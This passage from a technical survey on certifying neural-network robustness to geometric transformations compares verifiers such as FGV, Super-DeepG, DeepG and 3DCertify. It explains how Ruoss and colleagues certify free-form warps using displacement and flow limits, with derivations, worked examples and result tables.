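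The GPU accounts for only part of the gain. For the CIFAR10 batch that took Semantify-NN 22.81 seconds, FGV computed the enclosures in 0.0026 seconds on the GPU. When Yang and colleagues ran FGV on a CPU, one image at a time, it took 0.11 seconds, still about 200 times faster than Semantify-NN.

### What the speed-ups of 60 to 42,600 times compare

Yang and colleagues also claim that FGV certifies an image between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier verifiers. Both figures come from comparisons with DeepG. The largest speedup is for MNIST rotations within ±30 degrees, where DeepG took 19.12 seconds per image and FGV took 0.00045. The smallest is for CIFAR10 with small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, where DeepG took 163.26 seconds and FGV took 2.725.

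Both verifiers ran on the same machine, with a 24-core processor and an Nvidia A100 GPU, but they certified different networks. DeepG's were trained with adversarial pixel noise, while FGV's had the same architecture but were trained by Yang and colleagues to suit FGV. The ratios therefore reflect differences in training as well as verification, and we can't infer from them how fast FGV would reach DeepG's certified rate on DeepG's networks.

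The two methods also processed different numbers of test images, 100 for DeepG and all 10,000 for FGV, which ran in batches of up to 10,000. FGV's time per image, 0.00045 seconds, is the total time divided by the number of images, so the whole MNIST test set took about 4.5 seconds. A single image run alone would take much longer than 0.00045 seconds, because the time spent computing the weights would not be spread over other images.

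### Super-DeepG finds the best line without a solver

DeepG was hard to move to a GPU because it solves a separate linear program for each pixel and corrects the resulting line with a search in which every step depends on the one before. Cohen and colleagues replaced both the linear programs and the search in Super-DeepG, published in April 2026.

The linear program looks for the line aθ + b that stays below all P sampled pixel values and is as close to them as possible on average. Write $g_p$ for the pixel value at the sample $\theta_p$, and $\bar g$ and $\bar\theta$ for the averages over all samples. The average distance is

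$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(g_p-a\theta_p-b)=\bar g-(a\bar\theta+b).$$

Since $\bar g$ is fixed, the best line is the one with the highest value at $\bar\theta$ that does not go above any sample. This line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise we could raise it and get a higher value at $\bar\theta$.

Suppose the line touches sample p. Its height at $\bar\theta$ is then

$$g_p + a(\bar\theta-\theta_p),$$

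and only the slope a remains to be chosen. Each sample to the right of $\theta_p$ sets an upper limit on the slope, because a steeper line would pass above it. Each sample to the left sets a lower limit. If $\theta_p$ lies to the left of $\bar\theta$, a steeper line is higher at $\bar\theta$, so we take the largest slope allowed:

$$a=\min_{\theta_k>\theta_p}\frac{g_k-g_p}{\theta_k-\theta_p}\qquad\text{if }\theta_p<\bar\theta.$$

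If $\theta_p$ lies to the right of $\bar\theta$, a smaller slope is better, so we take the smallest one allowed:

$$a=\max_{\theta_k<\theta_p}\frac{g_k-g_p}{\theta_k-\theta_p}\qquad\text{if }\theta_p>\bar\theta.$$

If the two are equal, every allowed slope is equally good. Super-DeepG tries each sample as the touching point and keeps the best valid line. The calculation consists of subtractions, divisions and comparisons, which a GPU can do for all pixels at once.

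The made-up pixel θ − θ²/2, sampled at 0, 0.5 and 1, has the values 0, 0.375 and 0.5, and $\bar\theta$ is 0.5. For a line through the first sample, the other two limit the slope to at most 0.75 and 0.5, so the best choice is 0.5θ. No valid line passes through the middle sample, because the first sample requires a slope of at least 0.75 and the last requires one of at most 0.25. A line through the last sample needs a slope of at least 0.5, so the best choice is again 0.5θ, which is also the line that the linear program found.

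Cohen and colleagues print the two cases the other way round, apparently by mistake. For the rightmost sample, their formula takes a minimum over samples further to the right, but there are none. Applied literally to the made-up pixel, it gives no valid line. A wrong slope would make the enclosure looser but not unsound, because the correction that follows lowers any line far enough to keep the enclosure sound. Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every test, which suggests that the software uses the right rule.

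With two parameters, as in translation, the line becomes a plane, and some optimal plane touches three samples, so Super-DeepG tries every set of three. Ten samples give 120 sets, but 1,000 would give about 166 million. Ten are usually enough. For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues found no major improvement beyond ten samples, even with cells as wide as 6 degrees.

### A fixed grid replaces the search

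The line may still pass above the pixel curve between samples. DeepG uses branch and bound to find by how much. Super-DeepG instead divides the whole cell into N equal pieces at the start. On each piece, it bounds the distance between line and curve as DeepG does, using the value at the midpoint and a Lipschitz constant L. The lowest of these bounds determines the correction.

For a cell of width w, each piece extends w/(2N) to either side of its midpoint. The uncertainty is therefore at most Lw/(2N), and to keep it within a tolerance ε the verifier needs

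$$N\ge\frac{Lw}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the MNIST tests, L was at most 29. A cell of 1 degree is about 0.0175 radians wide, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about 250 pieces. Many of them lie where the line is not close to crossing the curve, and DeepG would have left those parts undivided. The extra pieces add little time on a GPU, which evaluates them all together. Super-DeepG also computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each piece, which usually makes the correction smaller. Cohen and colleagues computed these constants with Batten and colleagues' PWL code.

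### How much faster Super-DeepG is

Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG and Super-DeepG on the networks that DeepG's developers had published, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The rates below are shares of all 100 images, and the times are averages per image for the whole certification.

| Dataset and range | Cell size | DeepG | Super-DeepG | Super-DeepG with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
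| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98%, 210.72 s | 98%, 0.40 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86%, 48.38 s | 86%, 1.14 s | 86%, 0.13 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65%, 2,389.70 s | 65%, 7.58 s | 65%, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69%, 248.13 s | 75%, 0.83 s | 75%, 0.20 s |
| CIFAR10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 69%, 278.29 s | 69%, 0.71 s | 69%, 0.18 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixels | 98%, 460.93 s | 98%, 1.34 s | not reported |

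The headline speed-up of 526 times comes from the first row. For CIFAR10 rotations, the speed-up is 315 times, or about 1,260 times with ten samples. On MNIST, the run with 1-degree cells was faster than the first run with 6-degree cells because it used ten samples instead of 1,000 and about 250 pieces per cell instead of 14,500.

DeepG ran on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor because it has no GPU support, while Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia Tesla V100 GPU. Super-DeepG also replaced the DeepPoly network verifier with CROWN or a combination of CROWN and intervals. Cohen and colleagues did not run Super-DeepG on a CPU, so their results don't show how much the new formulas, the GPU and the change of verifier each contributed to the gain. The cause of the six additional CIFAR10 images certified under scaling is unclear for the same reason.

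DeepG was also unusually slow in these tests, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to a weaker processor and the software container in which they ran it. For CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees, Yang and colleagues had earlier measured 78.18 seconds per image for DeepG, a thirtieth of the time in these tests, and it certified the same 65 of 100 images, though the settings may have differed. Compared with the earlier time, Super-DeepG would be about 10 times faster, or 41 times with ten samples.

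The comparison with PWL is less direct because Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL and used its published results. With 6-degree cells on MNIST, PWL certified 91 of 100 images in 28.3 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 86 in 1.14 seconds each. PWL's enclosures are more precise for cells of equal size, but Super-DeepG is fast enough to use smaller cells. With 1-degree cells, it certified 98 images in 0.40 seconds each.

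### FGV and Super-DeepG on the same networks

Cohen and colleagues ran both fast verifiers on the V100. They began with the networks trained for FGV and chose Super-DeepG's cell size so that both verifiers certified roughly the same share of the first 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and range | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 94.2% in 0.0020 s, cells of 0.25° | 94.3% in 0.17 s, cells of 2° |
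| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 63.2% in 1.04 s, cells of 0.0002° | 63.1% in 0.97 s, cells of 0.0125° |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 13.1% in 0.79 s, cells of 0.001° | 13.0% in 1.28 s, cells of 0.08° |

On CIFAR10, Super-DeepG needed about 60 times fewer cells than FGV but took almost 60 times longer on each, so their total times were about the same. On MNIST, it needed only 8 times fewer cells, and FGV was 85 times faster. On networks like these, interval bounds are already good enough, and tighter linear bounds save little work.

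The results were very different on networks without such training. Cohen and colleagues used DeepG's networks for MNIST and CIFAR10, and a network from a 2024 verification competition for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives shares of the first 100 test images. For FGV, it shows the best rate across all cell sizes.

| Dataset and range | Clean accuracy | FGV, best rate | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
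| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 23% | 65% |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 24% | 75% |
| CIFAR10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 23% | 69% |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 59% | 35% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 59% | 47% | 48% |

Super-DeepG's advantage is large on CIFAR10 but almost disappears for scaling and shearing on Tiny ImageNet. For Tiny ImageNet rotations, FGV ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried cells smaller than 0.0002 degrees, so 10% may not be FGV's limit.

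Super-DeepG was also faster in most of these tests. It took 1.90 seconds per image for CIFAR10 rotations, while FGV took 44.40 seconds to reach 23%. But a test set of 100 images puts FGV at a disadvantage, because FGV spreads the time spent computing the weights over the batch. With cells of 0.0002 degrees, FGV took 5.39 seconds per image on the 100 CIFAR10 images and 1.04 seconds on the 10,000 images of the previous comparison, although the two networks have the same architecture. Batch size probably explains the difference, but it does not affect the certified rates.

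### Why FGV stalls at 23%

For CIFAR10 rotations, FGV certified 6% of the images with cells 0.002 degrees wide, 19% with cells of 0.0002 degrees, and 23% with cells of 0.00002 degrees. Reducing the width to 0.000002 degrees certified no additional images and raised the time per image from 44 to 443 seconds. For scaling, the certified share stayed at 24% as the cells were made a hundred times smaller.

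Cohen and colleagues report the stall but don't give a cause. They say FGV loses precision because it bounds each operation separately and propagates intervals through the network. This explains why FGV needs tiny cells, but not why even smaller ones stop helping. As a cell shrinks towards a single angle, the pixel intervals shrink towards a single image, and the class-score intervals shrink towards the network's actual scores. Super-DeepG proved 65 of the 100 images robust. If those proofs are valid and the arithmetic is exact, FGV must also certify all 65 once its cells are small enough.

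Rounding is one possible explanation. PyTorch, the software on which FGV runs, uses 32-bit numbers by default, and just above 1 these are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The smallest scaling cells were 5 × 10⁻⁹ wide, so the program cannot represent the ends of most cells accurately, and the widest intervals may stop shrinking. Neither group reports testing this, which could be done with higher-precision arithmetic. Yang and colleagues had already found that, on their own Tiny ImageNet networks, using cells less than a fifth as wide as those used in training hardly raised the certified rate.

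### Taylor bounds for point clouds

For some data, such as point clouds, the lines can be found without sampling or a search. A point cloud represents an object as a list of points in space, such as those a laser scanner measures. Rotating it changes each point's coordinates by a smooth formula, with no pixel grid or interpolation. Lorenz and colleagues used this in 3DCertify, a verifier for networks that classify point clouds.

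Their method starts from the tangent to a coordinate's curve at the midpoint t of the cell. For a coordinate f(θ), Taylor's theorem states that

$$f(\theta)=f(t)+f'(t)(\theta-t)+\tfrac12 f''(\xi)(\theta-t)^2$$

for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are the tangent. The last term is the error, and interval arithmetic on the second derivative gives it a guaranteed minimum and maximum. Adding these two numbers to the tangent gives a lower and an upper line, parallel to each other. The calculation has a fixed number of steps, whatever the width of the cell.

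Rotating the point (1, 1, 1) by an angle θ about the vertical axis changes its first coordinate to cos θ − sin θ, whose tangent at θ = 0 is 1 − θ. For a cell from −90 to 90 degrees, the tangent's error lies between −π²/4 and π²/8, or about −2.47 and 1.23. The two lines bounding the coordinate are then 3.7 apart, while the coordinate varies by only 2.4, so the enclosure is useless. For a cell from −1 to 1 degree, the lines are less than 0.0002 apart. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the cell's width.

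This method does not carry over directly to rotated images because it requires a curve with a continuous second derivative, and the curves of interpolated pixels have kinks.

Lorenz and colleagues compared their bounds with a version of DeepG they had adapted to point clouds. They used PointNet, a standard network for such data, and 100 random objects with 64 points each. The rates are shares of the correctly classified objects, and the times cover only the calculation of the lines.

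| Transformation and limits | Taylor bounds | Adapted DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Shearing, 0.02 | 93.5%, 0.07 ms | 93.5%, 230 ms |
| Twisting, 10, and rotation, 1° | 57.6%, 3.04 ms | 60.9%, 580 ms |
| Twisting, 20, and rotation, 1° | 7.6%, 3.21 ms | 16.3%, 515 ms |
| Twisting, 20, tapering, 0.2, and rotation, 1° | 5.4%, 65 ms | 5.4%, 65,447 ms |

The last row shows a speed-up of about 1,000 times, but neither method certified much in that test. For shearing, the speed-up was even larger and the certified rate was high. The two methods certified the same share of objects in most tests, and the largest loss of precision was for strong twisting combined with rotation. The speed-up does not depend on a GPU. For 300,000 points rotated about one axis, the Taylor bounds took 0.104 seconds on one processor thread, while the adapted DeepG took 1,502 seconds on 16 threads of the same type of processor.

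Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the Taylor bounds could serve real-time applications, but the verifier still has to propagate them through the network. In a separate test with rotations within ±3 degrees, propagation took between 56 and 119 seconds for a cloud of 64 points, depending on a setting. Computing the bounds in 65 milliseconds instead of 65 seconds would therefore cut the total time by about half at best. For shearing, the adapted DeepG needed only 0.23 seconds to compute bounds, so the Taylor bounds would save almost no time.

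## How can free-form warps be certified?

Parameter splitting accounts for much of the success of the verifiers for rotation and scaling, and it is practical there because θ consists of only a few numbers. A free-form warp moves every pixel separately, so a warp of a 28×28 MNIST image has 1,568 parameters, two per pixel. Halving each parameter's range once would produce 2¹⁵⁶⁸ cells. A verifier for warps therefore has to enclose the full range at once.

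Ruoss and colleagues produced the first deterministic certificates for free-form warps in 2020 and published the work at the AAAI conference in May 2021. Their method computes the exact range of values each pixel can take. If the warp has to be smooth, the method also adds constraints that make neighbouring pixels move together.

### The displacement limit and the flow limit

A vector field τ assigns a displacement to every pixel. As with rotation, the displacement points from an output pixel to its source in the original image, so the output pixel at (i, j) takes the value interpolated at (i, j) + τ(i, j). Ruoss and colleagues consider only fields that keep this position inside the frame.

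The displacement limit δ is the farthest that any pixel may move. For a displacement of s to the right and t upwards, Ruoss and colleagues measure distance in three ways:

- |s| ≤ δ and |t| ≤ δ (the T∞ norm), which lets the pixel roam over a square
- √(s² + t²) ≤ δ (the T₂ norm), which gives a disc
- |s| + |t| ≤ δ (the T₁ norm), which gives a diamond

For the same δ, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a certificate for the square is the strongest. Most published rates are for the square.

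A limit on δ alone still allows neighbouring pixels to move in opposite directions, which can make a digit visibly jagged even with δ = 1. The flow limit γ rules out such warps. Between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, s may differ by at most γ, and so may t. A plain shift has a flow of 0 because every pixel moves by the same amount. Setting γ = ∞ removes the flow limit.

### Exact pixel ranges from a short list of positions

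Without a flow limit, each pixel moves independently, so the verifier only has to find the darkest and brightest values each pixel can take as its source position varies over the square, disc or diamond. There are infinitely many positions, but the verifier only needs to check a few that always include those giving the darkest and brightest values.

Within one grid cell, the interpolation formula multiplies out to

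$$g(s,t) = A + Bs + Ct + Dst,$$

where A, B, C and D depend on the four surrounding pixels. If we hold s fixed, g is a straight line in t. From any point inside the cell we can therefore move up or down without lowering g, until we reach the edge of the cell or of the allowed region. The same holds for moving without raising g. The minimum and maximum in each cell therefore always occur on the boundary.

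For the square, the boundary in each cell consists of horizontal and vertical segments. Either s or t is constant along each segment, so g is linear there and its extremes are at the endpoints. When δ is below 1, the square overlaps the four cells around the pixel. The corners of these four overlaps are nine points, where s and t are each −δ, 0 or δ.

The 3×3 image from the rotation example has the rows (0.55, 0.50, 0.42), (0.53, 0.49, 0.51) and (0.56, 0.62, 0.45). With δ = 0.5, its centre pixel can move up to half a pixel along each axis. If it doesn't move, its value is 0.49. Moving it half a pixel left, right, up or down averages two pixels, which gives 0.51, 0.50, 0.495 or 0.555. Moving it half a pixel along both axes averages four pixels, and the lowest of these averages is at the upper right, (0.49 + 0.51 + 0.50 + 0.42)/4 = 0.48. The exact range is therefore [0.48, 0.555].

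The diamond has slanted edges, along which s and t change together and the term Dst makes g a parabola. Its extreme may lie between the ends of the edge. In the upper right cell of the example,

$$g = 0.49 + 0.02s + 0.01t - 0.10st.$$

With δ = 0.8, the edge runs along t = 0.8 − s and g becomes 0.498 − 0.07s + 0.1s². g is 0.498 and 0.506 at the ends of the edge and 0.49 at the centre of the diamond, but it falls to about 0.486 at s = 0.35. A verifier that checked only the corners would miss this value and be unsound, so Ruoss and colleagues add the extreme of each parabola to the list.

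For the disc, the boundary includes an arc. At an extreme on the arc, the slope of g points directly towards or away from the disc's centre, which means that

$$t\,(B + Dt) = s\,(C + Ds), \qquad s^2 + t^2 = \delta^2.$$

Eliminating t leaves a degree-four polynomial in s, whose roots give the candidates. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate roots would not guarantee soundness, and say they compute the roots analytically with the Durand–Kerner method. But that method is an iterative approximation, so a strict proof would have to allow for its error. The error should be tiny, since g hardly changes close to an extreme, and it doesn't affect the results for the square.

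For images with one channel, the resulting box of pixel ranges is exact. As a pixel's source position moves, the pixel takes every value between its minimum and maximum, and it does so independently of the other pixels. Some warp within the limit δ therefore produces each image in the box. Few enclosures in this field are exact. With this one, if a proof fails because a MILP solver finds a misclassified image in the box, an allowed warp produces that image. Ruoss and colleagues show a digit on which their attack found no failure at δ = 0.3, although the MILP result implies that some warp causes a misclassification.

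The three channels of a pixel in a colour image share one displacement, but the box bounds each channel separately. Suppose a red pixel has a blue neighbour on its right and is otherwise surrounded by red. Shifting by s towards the blue gives 1 − s of red and s of blue, which always add up to 1. With δ = 0.5, the box lets red range over [0.5, 1] and blue over [0, 0.5], so it includes a dark red, with 0.5 of red and no blue, that no displacement produces.

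Ruoss and colleagues tried to estimate the looseness by sampling 10,000 vector fields with δ = 1. The sampled pixel ranges covered 98.84% of the computed box on CIFAR10 and 98.76% on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. This confirms that each channel's range is tight, but doesn't show whether the channels reach those values together. The figure was similar on MNIST, at 99.10%, where the box is known to be exact.

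### How the flow limit enters the proof

The box is too large for smooth warps, because it includes images whose neighbouring pixels moved in opposite directions. The flow limit would exclude them, but it restricts displacements, whereas a network verifier works with pixel values. Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with a pair of planes for each pixel, one below its value and one above:

$$\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 s + \lambda_2 t \;\le\; g(s,t) \;\le\; \upsilon_0 + \upsilon_1 s + \upsilon_2 t.$$

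A linear program finds the lower plane by minimizing the sum of the gaps between the plane and g at all candidate positions in the square, while keeping the plane at or below g at each one. The upper plane is found the same way, except that it must lie at or above g.

A plane that lies below g at all of the corner positions lies below it everywhere in the square. This is because subtracting a plane from g changes A, B and C but not the form of the expression, so the difference still has its minimum at one of the corner positions. These planes therefore need no correction after fitting, whereas DeepG has to lower its lines because a curve can dip below a line between two samples.

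The planes alone don't tighten the proof much, because each pixel in a warp has its own s and t, and only the flow limit links these values across pixels. Sloping bounds help in DeepG because all pixels depend on the same θ.

DeepPoly bounds a neuron by tracing it back to a weighted sum of input pixels, $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$. It would normally finish by inserting each pixel's minimum or maximum, depending on the sign of the weight. Ruoss and colleagues replace this last step with a linear program that minimises the sum over all pixel values and displacements, subject to the pixel ranges, the planes and the flow limit:

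$$-\gamma \le s_i - s_j \le \gamma, \qquad -\gamma \le t_i - t_j \le \gamma \qquad \text{for all neighbours } i, j.$$

An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of neighbours. Linear programs of this size are easy for a solver, but DeepPoly has to solve them repeatedly as it works through the network.

The MILP encoding adds the same variables and inequalities to its own. It still models the network exactly, but the planes are a relaxation, so when γ is finite, the solver may find a misclassified image that no smooth warp produces.

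### The flow limit in a two-pixel network

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the method with the toy network from the discussion of linear bounds. Its inputs are the left pixel's value p and the right pixel's value q, its hidden neurons output h and k after their ReLUs, and the margin is k + h. The image behaves like a row with the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, where p and q are the middle two. With δ = 0.5, p ranges over [0, 0.25] and q over [0.25, 0.75].

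In the original network, k is the ReLU of q − p + 0.125, and ordinary DeepPoly proves a margin of at least 0.125. A harder version has −0.125 in place of +0.125. DeepPoly uses h ≥ 0 and k ≥ q − p − 0.125, so the lowest margin it can guarantee is

$$q - p - 0.125 \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.25 - 0.125 = -0.125,$$

and the proof fails. This worst case needs q at its darkest and p at its brightest, which means that the right pixel reads half a pixel to its left and the left pixel half a pixel to its right.

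Now add the planes. Write $s_p$ and $s_q$ for the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The plane above p is 0.125 + 0.25$s_p$, and the plane below q is 0.5 + 0.5$s_q$. Inserting them gives

$$q - p - 0.125 \;\ge\; 0.25 + 0.5s_q - 0.25s_p.$$

If $s_q$ = −0.5 and $s_p$ = 0.5, the right-hand side is again −0.125, so the planes have gained nothing. With a flow limit of γ = 0.25, however, $s_q - s_p$ cannot fall below −0.25. Rearranging the same expression gives

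$$0.25 + 0.25s_q + 0.25(s_q - s_p) \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.0625 = 0.0625.$$

The margin is positive, and the network is robust to every warp with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25.

This network is also robust without the flow limit. Since h is the ReLU of 2p − q + 0.25, it is never smaller than that expression. Adding this lower bound to the bound on k cancels q and leaves a margin of at least p + 0.125, which is never below 0.125. DeepPoly can't prove this because it uses 0 as its lower bound for h. The flow limit made the proof succeed despite that loose ReLU bound, and it did the same on a larger scale in the experiments.

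### Certified rates at different flow limits

Ruoss and colleagues drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR10. One MNIST network was trained on adversarially warped images with δ = 0.5 (PGD training). The other networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which trains on bounds to make proofs easier. Their training targeted pixel noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10, rather than warps.

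The table gives certified rates for δ = 0.4 under the T∞ norm. Each cell shows the DeepPoly rate followed by the MILP rate, and MILP had a time limit of 5 minutes.

| Network | Clean accuracy | γ = ∞ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall, PGD | 97.5% | 6%, 89% | 40%, 91% | 75%, 98% | 77%, 99% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, DiffAI | 94.5% | 74%, 76% | 75%, 84% | 77%, 92% | 77%, 92% |
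| MNIST, ConvBig, DiffAI | 97.0% | 78%, 84% | 78%, 90% | 78%, 90% | 78%, 92% |
| CIFAR10, ConvSmall, DiffAI | 42.6% | 31%, 38% | 32%, 46% | 35%, 67% | 37%, 69% |
| CIFAR10, ConvMed, DiffAI | 43.6% | 36%, 42% | 37%, 51% | 43%, 57% | 43%, 58% |

These percentages are probably shares of the correctly classified images. They can't be shares of all 100 images, since the small CIFAR10 network reaches 69% but classifies only 42.6% of the test set correctly. *ERAN*, the verification software from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that includes the method, skips misclassified images and reports robust images as a share of the rest. If these percentages were calculated the same way, 69% corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 29%, and the 42% for ConvMed without a flow limit corresponds to about 18%.

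On the PGD-trained MNIST network, DeepPoly's rate rises from 6% to 77% as the flow limit γ falls to 0.001. MILP certified 89% of the same images with no flow limit, so at least 60 of the 71 percentage points that DeepPoly gained come from images that were robust to every warp with δ = 0.4, including jagged ones. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the network is less robust to jagged warps than to smooth ones.

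The small DiffAI network on MNIST is more robust to smooth warps than to jagged ones. With no flow limit, MILP certified 76% of images and took 1.7 seconds per image on average. The 100 images took 170 seconds in total, so none can have reached the 5-minute limit. Because the box is exact, each of the remaining 24% must have a warp that changes the prediction. With γ = 0.01, MILP certified 92%, so at least 16% of the images are vulnerable to some jagged warp but proved robust to smooth ones.

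Certification rates fall quickly as δ grows. With no flow limit, DeepPoly's rate on the PGD-trained network drops from 51% at δ = 0.3 to 0% at δ = 0.5, and MILP's drops from 97% to 76%. On ConvMed, DeepPoly's rate falls from 51% to 29% and MILP's from 56% to 34%.

The choice of norm also matters a lot once δ exceeds 0.3. The next table gives results for the small DiffAI network on MNIST with no flow limit, again with DeepPoly's rate before MILP's.

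| Allowed region | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (T∞) | 90%, 91% | 40%, 50% | 2%, 15% | 1%, 5% |
| Disc (T₂) | 95%, 95% | 70%, 74% | 13%, 33% | 2%, 13% |
| Diamond (T₁) | 96%, 97% | 75%, 79% | 23%, 43% | 4%, 21% |

The low rates at δ = 0.9 are mostly due to the network, not the verifier. For the diamond, MILP took 5.6 seconds per image on average, so at most one image could have reached the time limit. Therefore, for nearly all of the 79% of images that MILP did not certify, some warp of less than one pixel makes the network misclassify the image.

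### A smaller γ proves a weaker claim

Every warp that satisfies γ = 0.001 also satisfies γ = 0.1, but not the reverse, so a certificate for the smaller value covers fewer warps. Ruoss and colleagues state this restriction, but readers can easily underestimate how many warps it excludes.

Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 27 steps apart horizontally and 27 vertically, so with γ = 0.001 their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction. Such a warp is almost a pure shift. DeepPoly's 77% result at δ = 0.4 is therefore close to a result for shifting the whole digit by up to 0.4 pixels, which takes two parameters to describe instead of 1,568. For pure shifts, DeepG and Super-DeepG are far stronger, certifying nearly all images on another MNIST network for shifts of up to a full pixel.

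With γ = 0.01, the displacements of the corners can differ by about half a pixel, which permits a slight stretch or twist. At γ = 0.1, neighbouring pixels must still move nearly together, but distant parts of the digit can move in opposite directions. This is the smallest tested flow limit that still allows much of a free-form warp. At that limit, DeepPoly's certification rate is 40% on the PGD-trained network, and MILP's is 46% and 51% on the two CIFAR10 networks.

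### What the flow limit costs in time

The pixel ranges take at most 0.02 seconds per image to compute, even for ImageNet. The planes take longer, an average of 1.63 seconds for an MNIST image, 5.03 for CIFAR10 and 236 for ImageNet. The linear programs inside the network verifier add much more time. At δ = 0.4 on the small CIFAR10 network, DeepPoly needed 0.2 seconds per image with no flow limit and 94.7 seconds with a limit of γ = 0.1. The same limit increased MILP's time from 59.1 to 363.3 seconds. All these times are from a desktop computer.

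Ruoss and colleagues also tried k-ReLU, a verifier that tightens DeepPoly by bounding several ReLUs together. On the PGD-trained network at δ = 0.4, it certified 24% of images with no flow limit and 51% with γ = 0.1, more than DeepPoly but far fewer than MILP. It was also slower than MILP, taking 176 and 285 seconds per image, compared with 49 and 71 seconds.

The largest network in the experiments is a CIFAR10 ResNet with 108,000 neurons, trained with a provable defence against pixel noise. The MILP time limit for this network was 10 minutes.

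| ResNet, δ = 0.4 | γ = ∞ | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 72%, 77 s | 76%, 394 s |
| MILP | 87%, 446 s | 89%, 1,168 s |

The rates look high because they are percentages of the correctly classified images only. The ResNet classifies just 27.7% of the test set correctly, so 89% of those images is about 25% of the whole set.

The time limit makes MILP's rates lower bounds, and it seems to have distorted them in two places. On the PGD-trained network at δ = 0.3, the rate falls from 99% to 98% when γ shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001. On the small CIFAR10 network with γ = 0.1, it rises from 46% to 47% when δ grows from 0.4 to 0.5. In both cases the rate is lower for the setting that is easier to certify, which would not happen if the solver had unlimited time.

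The GPU methods that sped up geometric certification haven't been extended to free-form warps. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab offers a GPU version of DeepPoly in ERAN, but for vector fields it lists only ordinary DeepPoly and a version refined with mixed-integer linear programming. It also notes that ERAN's arithmetic accounts for rounding except in the linear and mixed-integer solver. Certificates with a finite γ always use such a solver, so their soundness depends on its numerical accuracy.

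### Less than a pixel, and no large rotations

To motivate the flow limit, Ruoss and colleagues show a handwritten digit that still looks natural but is misclassified after a smooth warp with δ = 3 and γ = 0.25. Their published certificates are for much smaller warps, with δ at most 0.9 in any test and at most 0.5 in tests with a flow limit.

Rotation is a special case of a vector field, so in principle these certificates cover it. But a rotation moves the corners of an image farthest, so δ = 0.5 covers only about 2 degrees on an MNIST image, and the 30 degrees that DeepG handles would need a δ of about 8.6. Ruoss and colleagues therefore recommend specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations.

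Their second reason, that a rotation needs a large γ because of a singularity at its centre, doesn't follow from their definition of flow. In a rotation by θ, the displacement changes by the same amount from each pixel to the next, including at the centre. For angles up to 90 degrees, this change is at most sin θ in either coordinate. At 2 degrees that is only 0.035, so the obstacle is the size of δ rather than γ.

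The two kinds of method could also be combined. Ruoss and colleagues suggest giving their pixel ranges to DeepG as its input image, which would certify a small warp followed by a rotation. They did not test this.

They also did not certify any ImageNet network, although computing the bounds is feasible at that size. Networks with ordinary training were not provably robust on ImageNet, and adversarially trained ones had very low clean and certified accuracy.

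### Deterministic work on warps since 2021

Ruoss and colleagues' method appears to remain the only deterministic one for free-form warps of still images. *DeformRS* (2021) handles vector fields by randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates. Later deterministic methods have added new warp shapes but kept the number of parameters small so that splitting remains possible.

Lorenz and colleagues certify the robustness of point cloud models to two non-rigid transformations, twisting and tapering. Twisting turns each horizontal slice of an object by an angle θz, proportional to its height z, so a point's first coordinate becomes x cos(θz) − y sin(θz). Every point moves differently, but the single number θ determines all the displacements. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also builds its image changes from parametric transformations,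 for controllers that act on camera images.

Related work on video perturbs the optical flow, the displacement of content from one frame to the next. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, describes a game-based approach that narrows down how large a change the network can withstand. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this approach considers only a finite set of neighbouring grid points. As of September 2026, *NNV3* (2026), a paper on a general verification tool, lists it as the only earlier formal verification of video classifiers.

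The newest extension concerns perspective. When a camera turns or moves, the image of a flat surface such as a road sign changes by a homography, which keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. Durand and colleagues bound pixel values under such changes. The source position is now a fraction, and its denominator depends on θ as well. For a camera with focal length f that turns sideways by θ, a pixel at horizontal distance d from the image centre has its source at

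$$f\,\frac{f\sin\theta + d\cos\theta}{f\cos\theta - d\sin\theta}.$$

The Lipschitz search requires a continuous function, so the denominator must be nonzero throughout the range. Apart from that, the procedure is the same one Batten and colleagues use for rotations, with a few parameters at most.

Durand and colleagues describe earlier methods as limited to statistical verification, pixel noise and affine transformations, which include rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. But vector-field certificates also cover other warps, at least when the movements are tiny. For example, a certificate without a flow limit already covers any change of perspective that moves every pixel by less than δ and none beyond the frame.

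## What do probabilistic certificates offer?

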